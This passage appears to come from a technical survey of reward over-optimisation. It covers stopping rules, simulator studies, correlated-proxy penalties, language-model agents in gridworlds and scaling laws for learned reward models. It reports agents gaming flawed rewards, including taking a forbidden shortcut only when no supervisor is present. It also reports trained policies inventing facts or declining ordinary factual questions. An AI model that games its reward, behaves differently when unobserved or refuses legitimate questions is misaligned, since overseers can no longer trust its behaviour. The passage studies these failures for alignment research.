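The further tests by Karwowski and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Larger angles went with larger drops, and the true return peaked later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, presumably because the shape of the region matters too. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The number of states had no significant effect.

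Steepest ascent simplifies real training. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path. This is plausible for exact calculations in small problems, but less certain for methods such as REINFORCE, which can get caught in the trap that Shang and colleagues describe.

### A rule for when to stop

Stopping at the edge would have saved the robot from the drop, but its designer cannot see the true return. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, then in the worst case it is at an angle φ + θ to the true reward. The step can therefore lower the true return only if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ.

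Since cos φ is the step's rate of gain as a fraction of the fastest possible rate, the designer can check this condition from the proxy alone. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible rate of gain).

The formal statement of this inequality is correct, but the paper's pseudocode reverses it and would stop training at the start.

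The robot's proxy can rise by at most 2.81 points per unit of distance. It rises at that rate until the robot reaches the edge, and at only 0.61 afterwards. With θ = 37°, the threshold is about 1.69, so the rule stops the robot at the edge with a true return of 1.75. If the designer knew that the angle was below 12°, the rule would let training continue, because no true reward that close to the proxy would fall along the edge.

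If the designer's estimate of the angle θ is correct, the true return never falls before the stopping point. On a path of steepest ascent, the rate of gain never increases from one segment to the next, so no later segment would be safe either. The policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any on the path. The rule prevented every drop in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But if the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

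The drawback is that training often stops too soon. Suppose the attic is really worth three times as much as the kitchen. The true return would then be 4.25 at the edge and 4.5 at the end. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 37° must still stop at the edge, and loses about 6% of the return. The losses in the experiments were much larger. The table gives Karwowski and colleagues' figures for the share of true reward lost by stopping early, for the version with the randomness bonus.

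| Type of problem | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a preferred path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These averages include the many cases with no drop to prevent, where stopping early could only lose reward, though it gained reward in some other cases. On average, maximising the flawed proxy gave a better result than the safe rule in every type of problem. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the safe rule when avoiding a decline is essential.

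Other forms of restraint face a similar trade-off. The KL penalties that developers use with language models discourage all movement away from the starting policy, whether it helps or harms. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined a penalty on changes in visit frequencies in several gridworlds, which are small tasks on a grid. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and a policy that hacked the proxy, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the real improvement.

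A third kind of restraint is to limit the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent gets disastrous results if it maximises a proxy that carries too little information about the true reward. Some proxy with the same amount of information can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

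The stopping rule would be hard to apply to a large language model because developers would have to estimate visit frequencies over an enormous number of states, as well as the angle between the proxy and a true reward they cannot write down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments to estimate the angle. They also propose pausing at the stopping point to learn more about the true reward, improving the proxy and then resuming training. They prove that this leads to the best policy if each round brings the proxy closer to the true reward and the angle between them shrinks to zero. In the robot example, the designer would pause training just before the robot began to abandon the kitchen and ask the owner how much the kitchen matters.

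## Simulated traffic, epidemics and gridworlds with flawed rewards

Tests in simulators of traffic or disease fall between the cleaning robot, which was simple enough to analyse on paper, and the SQL agent, which was too weak to optimise its reward very far. Researchers can train agents of different abilities on a flawed proxy reward, score them all on the true reward, and see whether the more capable agents exploit the flaw more.

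### Four simulators and nine proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt. Their agents drove some of the cars in a traffic simulation, set social-distancing rules during a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, or played the Atari game River Raid. For these environments they wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw:

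- Misweighting: the proxy has the right components but the wrong weights. One Atari proxy penalises jerky movement too little.
- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- Scope: the proxy covers too small an area, such as the speed of cars near a junction.

The researchers varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. As capability rose, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell abruptly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

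Not all of the declines were over-optimisation in the strict sense. With longer training on the Atari game, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising. But traffic agents with finer control of their acceleration earned a lower true reward for a similar proxy reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing for infections also tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy. The researchers built the flaws in deliberately, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail.

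### A parked car that raises the average speed

One abrupt change occurred in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The agent controls a car on the on-ramp, and a model of human driving controls the others. The agent receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and sets its own acceleration. The true reward favours a short average commute, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged normally. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, because merging would have lowered the average speed by slowing the more numerous cars on the highway.

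An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose nine cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits on the ramp, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed of the ten cars to 22.5 metres per second. The nine take 40 seconds each. If the tenth waits ten minutes before driving at the same speed, it takes 640 seconds, and the average commute doubles to 100 seconds.

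Waiting one minute would have cut the average commute to 46 seconds, so holding the car back briefly improves both measures. But the average speed at any moment is the same whether the car has waited for a minute or an hour, so the proxy never gives the agent a reason to set off.

A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with a trusted one to catch such changes. Their detectors measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed, but each did little better than chance on at least one test.

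### Proxies that work for the starting policy

Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The link fails only when a car does something that ordinary drivers almost never do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and calls a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

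The definition leads to a guarantee. Scale the visit frequencies so that they add up to 1, and write f for those of the new policy and f₀ for those of the base policy. The distance between them is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average, over the new policy's visits, of [f(s, a) / f₀(s, a) − 1].

Let ΔP and ΔT be the new policy's gains over the base policy in average proxy and true reward, and let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

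ΔT / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visit frequencies can raise that average by at most the square root of the product of the variance and χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

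The cleaning robot from the previous section illustrates the result. With the random policy as the base and the proxy that gives 3.5 points for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, the correlation r is about 0.79. The table converts the guarantees back to the scale used in that section.

| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
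| Random | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Where steepest ascent reaches the edge | 4.875 | 0.875 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Settle in the attic | 5.25 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.5 |
| Clean whichever room it starts in | 4.5 | 1 | 1.21 | 2 |

A designer who maximised the guarantee instead of the proxy would do better, preferring the policy at the edge to the one that settles in the attic. But the best policy for the owner has the lowest guarantee of the three trained policies, because its proxy return is too low to offset such a large change in behaviour.

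The guarantee covers only policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does, and it requires the designer to know r. It may also be of no use, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain.

### Why small changes in action can matter

The method trains the agent on the proxy return minus λ√χ². The theory sets λ to σ_P√(1 − r²), so a stronger correlation means a weaker penalty. Nobody can calculate visit frequencies exactly in a large simulator, so a second network learns to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's, and its output is used to estimate f/f₀.

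The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions instead, so it can stay small when outcomes change a lot. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one that it cannot leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance rises to 2%, that share falls to about a third, but the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is only about 0.004. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In the glucose simulator, slightly smaller doses of insulin eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The detectors that Pan and colleagues tried also compared actions, so they may have had the same weakness.

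The choice of χ² over KL divergence also matters. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy, each visit contributes 99 to the average that defines χ² divergence, but only log 100, or about 4.6, to the average that defines KL divergence.

The table gives the median true reward of five training runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. The tomato gridworld is a small task in which a robot should water plants but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered.

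| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up far worse than its base policy. The penalty on visits prevented this in every environment. In traffic and glucose, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic it achieved only 11%. In the gridworld it did better than training on the true reward, so that training must have stopped short of the best policy.

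For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In a test that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the χ² penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly more than the KL penalty, which raised it to 16.81.

For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, a choice that a real designer could not make. The glucose results also depend on which goal counts as the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues used the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward, whereas Pan and colleagues did the reverse.

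### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but do not rely on one proxy. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of them. With p = ΔP/σ_P, the worst-case gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

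r p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This guarantee is never lower than the earlier one. For the robot, it raises the guaranteed return from 1.43 to 1.61 at the edge and from 1.37 to 1.43 for settling in the attic. The guaranteed return for cleaning whichever room the robot starts in rises only to 1.24, so the best policy still looks the riskiest of the three.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that the earlier method's second network received too little training to estimate f/f₀ well, and that the agents still reached situations the base policy never visited. Training that network more reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns, even without the new objective.

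Agents trained with the new objective had higher worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. The higher worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the method maximises them. A more independent test in the traffic and pandemic simulators used 1,000 randomly weighted rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Over a wide range of these levels, the new agents had higher average returns and less variation.

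The designer still has to assume a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose the value with the best worst-case return, which ranged from r = 0.3 in traffic to r = 0.9 in glucose. This avoids looking at the true reward, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle which worst case is meaningful when nobody knows the real correlation.

### Language models on a grid

The simulator agents learnt their tasks from nothing, whereas a language model brings a good deal of ability to a task before training begins. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. The model reads a grid of symbols and replies with a move. In two of the tasks they used for training, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that represents the true objective:

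- Boat Race: the boat should complete laps of a track, but the observed reward is for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Stepping on and off a single arrow also earns it.
- Absent Supervisor: a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always does.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four larger models without training them. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompt mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, so a model could have scored low on the hidden reward because it inferred the wrong task. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They argue that unclear instructions are not the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told the goal.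 That score shows that a model can infer the task, but not that the others were exploiting a reward they had no information about.

A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a task testing whether models accept interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it misidentified the tile that shuts it down as an item to collect.

The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The table gives approximate results for the two largest.

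| Task and model | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

The hidden reward rose by at least 23 points in every row of Çağatan and Zhao's table, which contradicts their conclusion that training fails to improve it and can make it worse. The gap widened and the models exploited flaws in the reward, but this was not over-optimisation. It was also not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, if the untrained model is the base policy, because every trained model in the table beat it.

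The larger model did not exploit the reward more, either. In Absent Supervisor, the gap was about 15 points at both sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model had the higher hidden reward. This differs from the pattern in the traffic simulator, although the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks ended before training converged.

### Remedies that did not help

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore: the models find a rewarding strategy so quickly that they never try the safe one. They tested several remedies:

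- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual moves made from the same position, led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- A record of the last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

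Better exploration could not have solved Absent Supervisor. The shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is away, so a model that had tried every route would still take it.

In Boat Race, the problem is instead that two strategies earn almost the same observed reward. The trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 by completing laps, so training would do little to favour laps even if a model discovered them. Çağatan and Zhao suspected that GRPO's single score per attempt worsened the problem, but they report the GiGPO comparison only for other tasks.

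Poor exploration seems to be the problem in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are identical. The smaller models learnt to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, because they lost fewer points by ending the attempt quickly than by wandering about. One 14-billion-parameter run reached the real goal, but the others did not reach it reliably. A model can therefore settle on a bad strategy even when its reward has no flaw. In the other tasks, only a comparison with training on the true reward would separate the effects of poor exploration from those of a flawed reward.

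The tasks are also very simple. A model has four possible moves and at most 50 steps, and the exploit is easy to spot from the squares the model visits. Çağatan and Zhao leave open whether the results apply to agents that write code or use software tools.

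## Learned reward models tested against a known standard

Gridworld designers can write down the hidden reward and check any agent against it, but nobody can specify what makes a good reply to an arbitrary request. Chatbot developers therefore train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies and optimise the chatbot against that model. Researchers need a separate standard to measure how misleading this proxy can be.

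### How a reward model is learned

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, R(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. To fit this number to people's comparisons, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it, the probability that a rater prefers y₀ to y₁ is

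1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

A trained reward model's errors are hard to detect. Developers can test it on held-out comparisons, but the replies in those comparisons come from the same source as the training data. Optimisation moves the policy towards replies that nobody has compared. Collecting new human labels throughout training would expose the errors, but measuring small differences in quality takes a great many labels.

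Lambert describes a check from 2022 that needs fewer resources. Researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other model's score. The check misses any error that both models learn from the same raters.

### A large model in place of the raters

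Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a model whose verdicts cost almost nothing. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took a reward model with six billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. This is the gold reward model.
2. They generated pairs of replies to instructions and marked the one with the higher gold score as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which they kept for testing.
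3. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and used the gold model to score the results.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some answers that a small proxy with 12 million parameters ranked first among n candidates.

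| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search picked the right answer from ten candidates but not from a hundred. Results for single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

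### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted those curves against KL divergence, using the formula for best-of-n from the first section. To derive it, rank all possible replies by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's replies that score lower than a given one. For a random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n falls below some value v only if all n candidates do, which has probability vⁿ. The winner's density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes a reply at u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over winners:

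KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the winner. For 60,000 candidates, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the result is about 10.

The derivation assumes that the candidates are all different. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) consider a policy with only two possible replies, each equally likely. The best-of-n divergence from this policy cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.20 for n = 8 and keeps growing with n. They prove that the formula is an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact when every reply is so improbable that repeats among the n candidates are rare. Long replies usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

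### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and G(d) the average gold score relative to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their results:

- best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains run out.

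The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

The next table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

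| KL divergence | Candidates needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | – | – | 1.39 |

In this example, best-of-n achieves 96% of the best possible gain with 147 candidates and would need 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit on over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. On the fitted curve, the gain disappears when d reaches e times its value at the peak, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

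Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is more ad hoc. They chose it over several alternatives because it extrapolated better, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point.

Both curves have a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that under best-of-n the expected true reward always either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is, but this is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for replies between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy score, 1 for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward rises to 0.53 at n = 4, falls to 0.01 at n = 50 and rises again to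 0.63 at n = 10,000. The result does hold if the true reward, as a function of the proxy score, changes direction at most once. Even then there may be no peak, because a proxy that overrates common replies can lower the true reward from the start, as in an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. As the reward model grew, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and β fell for both methods. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, so nearly all the benefit came from the lower β. The fitted peak is very sensitive to β, so a small error in β could put the predicted peak far from the real one. In the example above, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.15 roughly doubles the height of the peak, from 1.48 to 3.01, and moves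 it from a KL divergence of 55 to one of 403.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

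The two policy sizes tested over-optimised to a similar degree, though two are too few to establish a trend. The policy with six billion parameters started with better replies than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, larger networks exploited the proxy more.

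### What the KL penalty does

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the reward becomes

R(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Lambert's textbook, by contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance.

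A penalty on distance from the starting policy does not account for where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that such penalties may therefore work only near that policy, where the reward model has seen similar replies.

Stopping early can still be worthwhile. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps with a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.005. The gold score levelled off while the proxy score kept rising, a stall rather than over-optimisation. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a decline. In a run with λ = 0.001, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at λ = 0.01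 and 0.05. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because these are single runs and drops across the whole study reached 0.10.

### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients, the total gain is

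k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra term grows with log k, so each additional round helps less than the one before.

Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a gold model with seven billion parameters, proxies with 70 million and a weak penalty (λ = 0.0001). In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. This did not happen in later rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

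However, the formula assumes that each round continues training the policy from the previous round, while the best method restarted the policy from the beginning every time and trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

Retraining may also have to be frequent. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps in every round, even though each update restored its agreement with the expert.

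### Limits on the possible gain

Some of the 2022 pattern follows from general mathematics. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a policy at KL divergence K can raise an average reward by at most

σ√(2K),

provided that the reward's distribution under the starting policy has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The limit applies to proxy and gold rewards alike, and no better training method can get round it. Best-of-n comes close. In the first section's example with normally distributed errors, the best of 1,000 items had an expected score of 4.58, and the limit at that divergence is 4.86. This explains why gains grow with the square root of the divergence at best, but not why the gold score eventually falls.

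Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a fraction p of the replies is relevant to any given prompt. The gain is then at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is Mroueh's limit. The second comes from the limited number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant replies in the data, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing none of them.

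If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 support at most 4.2. The two limits meet at KL divergences of 4.1 and 8.7, respectively, and a larger divergence cannot raise the maximum gain. Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify searching about ten times as many candidates.

The constants should not be taken literally, because the model assumes that a comparison gives no information about replies outside it, whereas a useful reward model generalises to them. The formula concerns the height of the peak and doesn't predict a decline after it. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average.

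Their experiments measured that height. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the best gold score that each proxy achieved with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is the data formula that was missing in 2022, although plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The advantage of √(log M) was statistically significant only for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from the starting policy and did not train any policies, so their results support the 2022 findings for best-of-n more than those for reinforcement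 learning.

### When the standard is also a model

All these gold scores come from models. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so by this standard searching 30,000 candidates produced a better answer than searching ten. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. Their proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its perfectly consistent labels, unlike a reward model trained on labels from human raters who disagree.

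Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families to avoid depending on a single model. The two agreed with each other on 91.4% of a sample of pairs, and separate AI judges agreed with their average on about 86%. To look for specific faults, the researchers also chose two proxies, based on Qwen and Llama, that were both 79.8% accurate on held-back comparisons. They asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

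| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

The policies already made up answers, and training on the Qwen proxy made this slightly worse. Training on the Llama proxy instead taught them to avoid answering, usually by explaining how to look the answer up. The accuracy figure did not predict this difference.

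A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reasoning judges produced policies with a lower peak gold rating. One policy trained by a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 on a chess-style rating scale. The gold model is also an imperfect standard here, since it agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs.

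Human ratings can also take the place of a gold model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that when a proxy is used to reweight a fixed set of items, the gain in human-rated quality starts out as

A√KL + B × KL,

which has the same form as the 2022 curve for best-of-n. A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings times the standard deviation of those ratings, so a perfect correlation gives Mroueh's limit. B may be positive or negative, and a negative B means that gains are slowing, not that they will reverse. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in several sets of human ratings, including ratings of summaries and translations, and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with A alone. When they trained a language model, it achieved only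 about half the gain that the reweighting theory gives at the same divergence, and that test again relied on a reward model for its scores. The predictions from human ratings covered KL divergences up to 0.10, whereas simply choosing the better of two replies has a divergence of about 0.19.

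## Rare outputs that the proxy overrates

A proxy that agrees almost perfectly with human ratings before optimisation can still be dangerous to optimise. Its few errors may be on outputs that are rare at first but that training makes common.

### How a KL penalty reweights outputs

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that has the highest average reward after the penalty is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z, with β = 1/λ.

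Here π₀ is the starting policy, r(y) is the proxy reward of output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of π₀. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient β in the fitted curves of 2022.)

To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the average penalised reward. For any policy π, this average becomes

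[log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)] / β,

which is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π is the tilted policy itself.

Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies an output's probability, relative to the other outputs, by exp(β). A weaker penalty means a larger β and more optimisation pressure. Real training only approximates this policy, because the number of training steps and the size of the network are limited.

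### One bad output in a thousand

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to show how a small error grows. Suppose a model gives a good output 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. A good output has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0, but a bad one has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of +1.

| β | Share of bad outputs | KL divergence |
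|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 7 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.4 |

This proxy looks very accurate on ordinary outputs. Its mean squared error is 0.004, and a developer who checked 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of finding no bad ones.

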